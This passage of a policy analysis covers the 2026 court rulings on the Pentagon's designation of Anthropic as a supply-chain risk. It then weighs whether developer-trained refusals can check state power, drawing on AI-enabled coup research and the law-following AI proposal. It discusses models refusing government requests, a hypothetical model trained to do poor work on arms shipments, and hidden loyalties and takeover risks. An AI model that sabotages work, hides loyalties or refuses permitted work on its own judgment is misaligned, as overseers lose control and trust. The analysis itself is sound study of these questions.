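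The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the law and its own rules required. Hegseth declared that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but the record contained no discussion of any. He did not discuss any in his six identical letters to congressional committees either. The Pentagon's regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, did so instead. Michael said that a reorganisation had moved this job to his office, but the Pentagon had not changed the regulation.

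Judge Lin also found the designation arbitrary because the stated reasons looked like a pretext. Hegseth announced the outcome on a Friday, Michael supplied the analysis on Monday, and Hegseth signed the designation on Tuesday. Michael then told Amodei that a deal was "very close".

Later events also cast doubt on the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic might poison its software. In April, after briefing senior officials at several agencies, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model that it was deploying for defensive cybersecurity. On 17 April Amodei discussed possible collaboration with the White House. According to news reports that the district court cited, NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) began using the model around then. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so one of the military's most secretive organisations was apparently installing new software from Anthropic. The government offered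 no evidence to explain this.

The judge's simplest ruling was on whether Hegseth could ban contractors from all dealings with Anthropic, including business unrelated to their Pentagon work. The government conceded that no statute allowed this, and asked her to assume that he could not have meant it. She refused because he had issued the order himself, with immediate effect, and had never withdrawn it. The Pentagon could also enforce the ban quietly by not renewing the contracts of firms that disobeyed.

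Finally, she found that the Pentagon and eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, acted unlawfully when they issued their own orders to drop Anthropic.

### What Anthropic lost, and what the Pentagon kept

Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, because the company had not shown that the president clearly lacked constitutional authority to issue it. She ruled the order illegal because it was retaliation and the government gave no hearing. Her ruling leaves open whether a president could tell agencies to drop a supplier for a better reason. She also dismissed one claim against five agencies that had taken only interim steps, including NASA and Veterans Affairs, and every claim against four bodies that had done nothing, including the National Endowment for the Arts.

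The judge wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". She set aside the section 3252 designation and permanently barred the agencies from carrying out the three measures, but left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. If the Pentagon had simply let those contracts lapse in February and bought from OpenAI, she would have had little to strike down.

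Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, thought this gave too little weight to the military's problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agreed that courts can still review government actions when national security is at stake, and that a company may criticise the government and refuse to do business with it. But he argued that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses of a model the military depends on.

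Judge Lin answered that the Pentagon can buy another model. This works well for the Pentagon's own purchases, but less well when a contractor builds Claude into a larger product. When the government raised this problem, she cited ordinary rules that bar contractors from giving subcontracts worth more than $45,000 to a company the government has debarred. But those rules exempt off-the-shelf commercial products, which arguably include the public version of Claude. The Pentagon could instead write a ban into each contract, which is slower but does not require it to accuse a company of being a saboteur.

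### The appeals ruling of 25 September

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on the section 4713 designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a national-security risk of the kind the 2018 law covers.

Judge Katsas started from Anthropic's account of how it trains its models. The company admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and Amodei has said that training on its written constitution gives the model an "identity, character, values, and personality". Anthropic presents this as a safety measure, but to the majority it meant that a supplier had built its own judgement into equipment that soldiers would rely on.

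The majority then considered Claude's reliability. The model's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing work for government users, and the recent dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether it would perform when needed. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

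There is little evidence for that prospect. The best-documented refusals came from the commercial Claude at a public health agency, and no public record shows Claude Gov refusing an order during an operation. Without asking whether a failure was likely, the majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility, and a cautious secretary does not have to wait for a missile battery to fail before replacing part of it.

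An openly declared restriction fits the legal definition less clearly. The best argument for the majority is the phrase "otherwise manipulate". The definition covers manipulating a product's design in order to "deny" its use, and a developer that trains a model to refuse has shaped its design to deny the user a function. The counterargument is that the phrase ends a list that begins with sabotage, malicious functions and the extraction of data. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the rest, and a refusal that the supplier publicly discloses is not much like a hidden off switch.

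Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words showed that it had other threats in mind. The trade association CCIA, which had filed a brief for Anthropic, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand. That concern is reasonable because OpenAI and Google also train their models to refuse some requests. If a trained refusal can be manipulation, the main difference between them and Anthropic is that the secretary trusts them.

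Anthropic's constitutional claims failed as well. The majority held that the Pentagon had satisfied due process by promptly telling the company about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then giving it a fair chance to object. The 2018 law lets an agency act before giving notice if an urgent national-security interest requires it. According to Anthropic (2026), the company received the notice on 4 March but did not receive the written determination until 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

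Judge Katsas agreed with Anthropic that its advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed it, but he disagreed about the cause of the exclusion. In the passages that Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces, he points out that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and that the Pentagon still gave it a $200 million award. The Pentagon kept negotiating even after Amodei's essay of January 2026, and acted only when Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential. Judge Katsas wrote that rhetoric like Hegseth's post "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether the government acted lawfully, and that in any case the post was mainly about the refused term.

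Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that the 2018 law did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not reach the question of speech. According to the case summary for the D.C. Circuit, she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the definition of a supply chain risk. This is almost certainly a mistake for "did not", since meeting the definition would be an odd reason to dissent from a ruling for the Pentagon. If so, she and Judge Lin agreed that Anthropic was not a supply chain risk, even though Judge Henderson applied the wider definition.

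### The same facts, read differently

The rulings conflict partly because the courts applied different legal tests and partly because they drew opposite conclusions from the same events. Judge Lin's test required an "adversary", while the D.C. Circuit's required only a "person". She also required the government to show that it would have acted even without Anthropic's speech, whereas Judge Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech was the cause.

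| Fact | Judge Lin | Judges Katsas and Rao |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon worked with Anthropic for two years despite its restrictions and advocacy | The restrictions were not the problem, so the public criticism must have been | The advocacy was not the problem, so the refused term must have been |
| Michael kept negotiating after Amodei spoke out | Officials did not believe that Anthropic was dangerous | Officials were not retaliating |
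| Hegseth's post attacked Anthropic's "rhetoric" | Direct evidence of motive | Colourful language about a contract dispute |
| An executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation | One question, with no attempt to interfere | A reason to doubt that Claude would perform |
| Claude refused some government requests | A problem with the commercial model, which Anthropic helped to solve | Evidence that trained restrictions can block government work |
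| Anthropic could object after the designation | Too late, since there was no emergency | Fair enough |

The timing cannot establish motive, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a public criticism and Anthropic's answer on the contract. A supplier that had only criticized the Pentagon or only refused its terms would be a better test, and OpenAI comes close. It signed the "all lawful purposes" term and publicly opposed the designation of Anthropic, and the Pentagon did not punish it. That supports Judge Katsas's view, though OpenAI's criticism was mild and the company had just given the Pentagon what it wanted.

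The breadth of the government's response supports Judge Lin. A dispute over a contract term can explain why the Pentagon would want Claude out of its weapons and intelligence systems, but not why a regulator of mortgage companies had to drop Claude or why the boot maker had to choose between Anthropic and the Army. The D.C. Circuit did not have to explain either, since it was reviewing only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. On the evidence in the two cases, Anthropic probably would have lost its Pentagon work over the refusal anyway, and anger at its public stance probably accounts for much of the rest of the government's response.

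### The position in December 2026

In practice, both rulings can be in effect at once. The D.C. Circuit's decision does not bind courts in California, and it did not revive the measures that Judge Lin had blocked. Civilian agencies may use Claude, and Pentagon contractors may use it in their other business, but the Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its own contracts and subcontracts.

Either ruling could still change. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and a majority of the court's active judges must vote for a rehearing to grant one. The case was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases in eight years are limited evidence, and full-court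 rehearings are rare, but the divided panel and the conflicting judgment in California make one more likely.

Both sides had agreed to pause the government's Ninth Circuit appeal against the March injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The D.C. Circuit has now ruled, but the Ninth Circuit does not appear to have issued a decision since. If the Ninth Circuit upheld Judge Lin's reasoning on speech, two federal appeals courts would disagree about whether the government retaliated against the same company in the same week, which would make the dispute a natural candidate for Supreme Court review.

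Meanwhile, the Pentagon says it has stopped using Claude. It had expected to finish moving its classified work to other models by October. The switch will be hard to undo even if Anthropic wins, because no court has held that the Pentagon must buy from Anthropic, and staff who have rebuilt their work around GPT or Gemini would have to rebuild it again. It is less clear what happened to the July 2025 agreement. According to the case summary, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic in March, but the government later told Judge Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

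Contractors must decide for themselves how careful to be. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The law does not require that, but a company with one team on an Army contract and another on a banking app may find it cheaper to ban Claude everywhere than to prove to an auditor that the Army team never used it.

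### What a developer can now refuse

A developer can still refuse to sell to the Pentagon or to drop a restriction. No court has ordered Anthropic to supply a model on the government's terms. Hegseth's threat to compel the company under the Defense Production Act remains untested, because he chose the designation instead.

A developer that refuses risks losing its contract and every subcontract for Pentagon work. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the secretary can impose this penalty without showing that the developer has sabotaged anything. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, Reuters reported, but it had enough revenue to absorb the loss. A start-up that earns half its income from firms building software for the Army might fail before its appeal is decided.

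How much risk a developer runs depends on how it refuses. The majority relied on Anthropic's contract terms in combination with the restrictions trained into Claude, the earlier refusals and the disputed operation. A developer whose limits appear only in its contract, and whose model does whatever a soldier asks, could argue that it has no means of disrupting an operation. The ruling therefore gives developers a reason to keep limits out of their models, even though limits there would do the most to stop an analyst from turning phone records into a list of protesters. OpenAI says it can block requests while the Pentagon is using its models. If OpenAI and the Pentagon had a dispute, that ability would be easier to describe as a threat to operations than anything Anthropic could do to Claude Gov.

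Asking questions is now risky too, unless the contract provides for them. One executive's remark to a contractor counted against Anthropic in Washington, even though Amodei had told the Pentagon the company did not object to the operation.

Public criticism is safer than refusal, at least for a developer that has signed. Both courts held that the First Amendment protects a company's advocacy on AI. A developer that criticises the Pentagon while refusing its terms is in a weaker position, because the government can attribute the penalty to the refusal. The government would have to prove that claim in California, but in Washington the developer would have to disprove it.

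The government is also less able to extend the penalty to other agencies and to contractors' private business. It has conceded that no statute lets the Pentagon control what contractors do in their private business, and Judge Lin's judgment bars agencies from carrying out the president's order. But each agency head can use the 2018 law separately, with a written finding of risk to national security. The Department of Homeland Security could probably make that finding more easily than a housing regulator. The Pentagon also has wide discretion in choosing contractors, and a firm that keeps using Claude in its other business and then loses a bid may never learn why it lost.

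## Whether a developer's refusal can limit state power

The courts treated Anthropic's refusal as a matter of procurement and free speech. Researchers who worry that AI could concentrate political power also see it as a possible limit on state power. A ruler who wants to use force or surveillance against the public has always needed many people's help, and some of them refuse. If obedient AI models take over their work, that check weakens, and the limits that developers put on government models might replace part of it.

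### The people a ruler needs

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) assess the risk that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects. In their online summary, *AI-enabled coups*, they point out that even dictators rely on others, because they need soldiers to use force and civil servants to govern.

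In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal has also worked in Washington, on a smaller scale. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the National Security Agency ran a warrantless surveillance programme called StellarWind, which government lawyers had approved in secret. In March 2004 the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to sign a renewal, and several senior officials prepared to resign with him. President Bush then suspended the part of the programme that collected internet records in bulk. Four months later a secret court approved a version of it, so the refusal interrupted the collection and led to a judge reviewing it.

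Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could remove the need for such people. A leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone could hide a loyalty in systems that seem to serve everyone. Or a few people could keep the most capable models for themselves.

The July 2025 awards are most directly relevant to the replacement of staff with AI. Each soldier in a unit of a thousand might refuse an order, but a thousand copies of one model will mostly give the same answer, so whoever decides how the model responds decides for the whole unit. Training the model to refuse an order could therefore stop all thousand copies from carrying it out.

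Surveillance needs fewer people than a coup but still needs some. At an hour per person, a hundred analysts would take about three months to profile 50,000 protesters, and any of them could go to a newspaper. With a capable model, one analyst and a supervisor might be enough. Amodei warned in his January 2026 essay, which the ACLU and CDT quote, that it might become plausible to generate "a complete list of anyone who disagrees with the government".

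The coup argument applies only loosely to what the Pentagon bought in 2025. Davidson and colleagues are concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attack. A model that fills in equipment orders does not pose that risk. But the Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of their release, and terms written for that model may still apply when a much more capable one replaces it. The surveillance argument does not depend on more capable models, because today's models can already read posts and match records.

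People are also an imperfect check on state power. Field (2026) notes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that some lawmakers regard recent firings of top military leaders as politically motivated. A president can dismiss a general who is reluctant to give an order, but must still find another officer who will give it and soldiers who will carry it out.

### Buying models that refuse illegal orders

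Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against helping with coups in government contracts and in the documents that set out how a model should behave. They say models should follow the law, and government models should not serve a party's interests. They also advise governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues made a related proposal in 2025, called law-following AI. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates it as the principle that advanced AI agents should refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people they work for. The proposal draws on the law of agency, which assumes that human agents have an independent duty to obey the law. An accountant who falsifies the books, for example, is still to blame if the boss asked for it. O'Keefe and colleagues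 consider government one of the settings where this matters most. A procurement office that followed the proposal would buy only AI agents designed to refuse illegal orders.

In principle, the Pentagon could accept a model that refuses only illegal orders, even under an "any lawful use" contract, because the model would still follow lawful ones. But someone has to decide what is legal. ACLU and CDT point out that government lawyers secretly approved both StellarWind and the CIA's torture programme, and that their reasoning was widely rejected once it became public. A model that treated the lawyers' approval as final would have helped with both programmes. To refuse, it would have had to overrule the government's lawyers, which is close to the "operational veto" that Emil Michael accused Anthropic of seeking.

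Military law has a compromise for soldiers, who must presume that an order is lawful unless it is plainly criminal. A model trained to that standard should refuse to help fire on a peaceful crowd, but would probably follow an order of doubtful legality. It would also need a way to report orders that might be unlawful. POGO, a watchdog group, has asked Congress to clarify how the armed forces handle allegedly unlawful orders, and a procedure written for soldiers could be a starting point for one covering models.

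A model that follows the law perfectly could still help with anything the law doesn't forbid. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws written for people may be inadequate for acts that are harmless when a person does them but harmful at AI's speed and scale. Buying location data to follow one phone home is an old investigative technique, but doing this for every phone at a protest is mass surveillance. The proposal therefore offers more protection against a coup, which is plainly illegal, than against the surveillance that Anthropic wanted to rule out.

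### Whether a company may refuse an elected government

The Pentagon and its supporters, including Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, object that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations go ahead. Even someone who likes Anthropic's two restrictions could reasonably share this worry. Another developer's chief executive, whom voters could not remove, might oppose arming Taiwan and train a model to do poor work on the shipments.

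Critics of military contracting similarly fear that contractors could shut off or restrict critical systems for arbitrary reasons. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes this concern and gives the Maven Smart System as an example of dependence. The Army uses Maven to analyse drone footage and satellite images, but licenses it from Palantir rather than owning it. Licensing gives the military less reason to build its own expertise.

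The best argument that a company's refusal is not a veto is that the government can still act without its help. The Pentagon can use its own staff, buy another model or build one. If Congress has authorised an operation and the company's limit is in the contract, officials can plan around that limit. A veto would let the company halt the operation whatever officials did.

ACLU and CDT add that voters have often not decided the matter, as with AI profiling from purchased data. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has acknowledged that the government could never have forced billions of people to carry tracking devices, yet smartphones have had that effect. A company that refuses to help with such profiling is rejecting an agency's reading of old law rather than a decision by voters.

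This reply works well when a developer publishes its limits before the sale, but badly when the developer interprets vague rules case by case or hides its preferences in the model's training. The trade association CCIA, which supported Anthropic in court, complained that contractors no longer knew what to expect, and officials can make the same complaint about a vague usage policy.

A deeper disagreement is about how far to trust elections. The Pentagon's argument depends on the government remaining accountable to voters and courts. Davidson and colleagues worry about leaders who use AI to escape that accountability, perhaps after winning an election. The Pentagon's argument is stronger in ordinary times, but a limit that developers add only once a coup has begun would come too late. This is a reason to prefer a few narrow limits agreed in advance to a general right to object.

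### Whether the refusal of one supplier matters

Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon had eight other suppliers for its classified networks by 1 May. If one of them accepts a use, the others' refusals do not prevent it. Suppose each developer has a 70 per cent chance of refusing some abusive but lawful request, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them refuse is 24 per cent with four developers and 6 per cent with eight.

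Davidson and colleagues' advice to use several suppliers protects the government against a hidden loyalty in one company's model, but it also makes it easier for the government to find a model that will do what another refuses. The government could keep the protection and avoid this problem only if every supplier had to meet the same minimum standard.

A refusal can still have an effect before a replacement is ready. The Pentagon expected to need about seven months, until October, to move its classified work off Claude, while a coup succeeds or fails in days. If the models a plotter depends on refuse to help, a replacement that takes months to install would come too late. But this works only if the other installed models refuse too, since users of GenAI.mil can switch from Gemini to Grok in a few seconds.

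Public refusal also influences people outside the contract. OpenAI had claimed to share Anthropic's limits, and within three days of signing it published an added clause on purchased data. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed rules on military AI, and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) linked them to the dispute. Anthropic's refusal, like Comey's in 2004, gave other institutions a reason to examine the question. It is hard to know how much they would have done without it, because OpenAI also faced critics and the war with Iran had drawn attention to military AI.

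The objection is therefore largely right about any single use, but refusal does have some effect. A developer that refuses quietly and loses the contract probably achieves little beyond keeping its own model from being used.

### Limits that the developer cannot monitor

Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude, so the Pentagon could break a contractual limit without the company's knowledge. A person under surveillance might not find out either. ACLU and CDT describe "parallel construction", in which investigators build a second trail of evidence to hide how they first found a suspect. A protester who ends up in court might see a record of a routine traffic stop and never learn that a model had put their name on a list.

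Most rules on secret programmes depend on insiders. A lawyer can cite a ban in the contract, and an inspector general can investigate a breach of it. Officials do sometimes act on such rules, even when doing so damages their careers. But AI may replace these insiders. If the work needs two people instead of a hundred, there are far fewer potential witnesses.

The argument that a developer's refusal can limit state power applies better to a limit trained into the model than to a contractual one, because a trained limit doesn't depend on someone noticing a violation. It can still fail, and further training on military data, which Anthropic's July 2025 award was meant to include, can unintentionally weaken refusals.

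An inspector general with a security clearance, rather than the developer, could do the monitoring. The inspector general could review the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitor records, along with a sample of the prompts, and report breaches to the intelligence committees of Congress. The company would get no access to secrets and no power over operations. None of the published contract terms provides for this. The president can dismiss an inspector general, so the arrangement would be imperfect, but it would be better than relying on an agency to report its own breaches.

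### The power of the developer

Davidson and colleagues count the leaders of frontier AI projects among the most likely coup plotters, and they warn that AI models could have secret loyalties that would be hard to detect. A developer that can train a model to refuse a general's orders may also be able to train it to follow the developer's own. Michael raises a similar concern about a "black box".

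A developer can have the power to refuse a state's requests without having much power to direct what the state does. If Claude refuses to compile a list of protesters for an agency, the agency is no worse off than before it had Claude. But Anthropic would gain a new power over the state if Claude secretly followed the company's orders.

A model that refuses one party's lawful requests and grants the other's can influence who governs. An army that has dismissed its analysts and drone operators cannot fall back on them if a model refuses, so the refusal would leave it worse off. Outsiders also cannot easily tell a publicly declared value from a hidden loyalty by inspecting a model, since training produces both.

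The developer can reduce the danger by publishing its limits and letting independent teams search for hidden ones. Using a fixed copy of the model that the developer cannot alter also helps. By that standard, Claude Gov gives Anthropic less power than OpenAI has, if OpenAI really controls its own safeguards. But that control would also make OpenAI the stronger check on the government. Any design that lets a company stop an abuse in progress also lets it stop a legitimate operation. The safest compromise is probably a small set of trained refusals that the developer and the government have both tested before the model goes into service.

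### What Congress has already required

A statute would resolve much of this, because elected representatives would set the limit, it would apply to every supplier, and no company would gain discretion over operations. Congress usually puts such provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence-policy bill, which it nearly always passes.

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that the act for fiscal year 2026, passed in December 2025, already requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days if it waives Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. If the Pentagon had waived the senior review of the drone in the valley, Congress would have learned of it, though possibly after the drone had flown.

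The same act orders a team led by the CDAO to create a common way to assess AI models, including their compliance with ethical principles. The team has until June 2027 to finish the method and until January 2028 to assess the major systems already in use, defined as those with at least 500 users a year. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems might have fewer. This gap matters if, as Davidson and colleagues argue, the danger is that a few people get exclusive access to the most capable AI.

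Neither requirement forbids a use or would have settled the dispute with Anthropic. An assessment completed in 2025 might still have given both sides useful evidence on whether Claude was reliable enough to use in a weapon.

### The bills of 2026

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal year 2027 act on 10 June. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces the draft's AI provisions mainly to a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The provisions also include much of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Small Wars Journal (2026) credits Kelly with the requirement of "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force.

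The committee's draft would put the Pentagon's review process for weapons into law and add detail. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon's independent testing office would check that each system works against an enemy who adapts, although the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. A new database would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but it does not include the ban on AI for nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in a separate bill.

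The committee largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons, so the drone in the valley could still fly if it passed the tests. Anthropic's ban would still go further than the law. But the statute would address Amodei's main concern, that the models are not reliable enough, and it would do so for every supplier. Hegseth's "Barrier Removal Board" could not waive the rules, because it can waive only non-statutory requirements. It is unclear whether the directive's own waiver for urgent military need would survive, because the draft does not address it directly.

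The surveillance provision could have changed the dispute more. According to Bloomberg Law, the draft would ban the use of AI or autonomous technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. If that ban is as broad as it sounds, the analyst's list of protesters would be illegal. "Any lawful use" would then exclude it, and Anthropic would have given up much less by accepting the term.

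However, the Arms Control Association found the committee's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in the other Democratic bills. A U.S. Senate (2026) draft on Coons's website refers to "long-standing frameworks protecting the privacy and civil liberties of United States persons". The ACLU and CDT consider those frameworks full of gaps, including one for purchased data. If the final ban exempts whatever the frameworks allow, the analyst's lawyers could still rely on the same gaps.

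The House bill would place lighter demands on the Pentagon, giving it a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends a use of force. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print Final*, an early subcommittee text, also contains a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying models rapidly. The Pentagon would still write most of the rules for the named commander responsible for the drone.

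Several separate bills have had less success. The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act Text* (2026), a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention. The Pentagon's directive counts a weapon as autonomous only if it can "select and engage" them. Because of the "or", Schiff's definition could cover a drone that homes in by itself on a launcher a human has chosen, though the directive calls such a drone semi-autonomous. It might also cover a targeting system that only picks out launchers for a human to attack.

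S. 4682, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would require human judgement in autonomous weapons. Another bill before Congress, S. 4656, lists "materially concerning model behavior", such as deception, evasion of safeguards and unauthorised autonomous action, apparently as matters to report. A duty to report them would have addressed part of Michael's fear of a hidden fault more directly than an "any lawful use" clause, which would not reveal one.

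Basumallik and colleagues note that both chambers' drafts would promote competition in AI procurement. That would give the Pentagon more alternatives to a developer that refuses. None of the provisions they highlight would decide whether a supplier may restrict a lawful use, the question that divided Anthropic and the Pentagon.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Likely effect on the dispute |
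|---|---|---|
| NDAA for fiscal year 2026 | In force; model assessments due by January 2028 | Congress hears of waived weapons reviews; no use forbidden |
| Senate committee's NDAA for 2027 | Blocked on the Senate floor; no sign of enactment | Statutory tests for weapons; might make the surveillance restriction largely unnecessary |
| House NDAA for 2027 | Passed the House; no sign of enactment | Clearer responsibility for weapons; little apparent change on surveillance |
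| Separate Senate bills | No sign of enactment | Some might cover more weapons or reveal faults in models |

### Why the limits were not yet law

The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. The Senate's version won a vote of 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed to reach the floor. AI had little to do with either result. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that Democrats in both chambers objected to the war in Iran. The House also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a voter identification bill that had already stalled in the Senate.

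By September the two chambers were preparing to negotiate a common text, and POGO noted that the Senate might negotiate from its committee's draft alone. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the two versions in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. A week later, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include strong limits. Tiahrt's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) suggests that the bill was still pending on 17 November. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must start again.

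The administration can change Directive 3000.09 without waiting for Congress. On 5 June President Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, so that the Pentagon adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A model that refuses a plainly illegal order could meet that description, since the chain of command is subject to law, but so could a model that never refuses. It is unclear whether Hegseth met the September deadline. If he loosens the directive before Congress acts, the limit on autonomous weapons in OpenAI's contract might loosen too.
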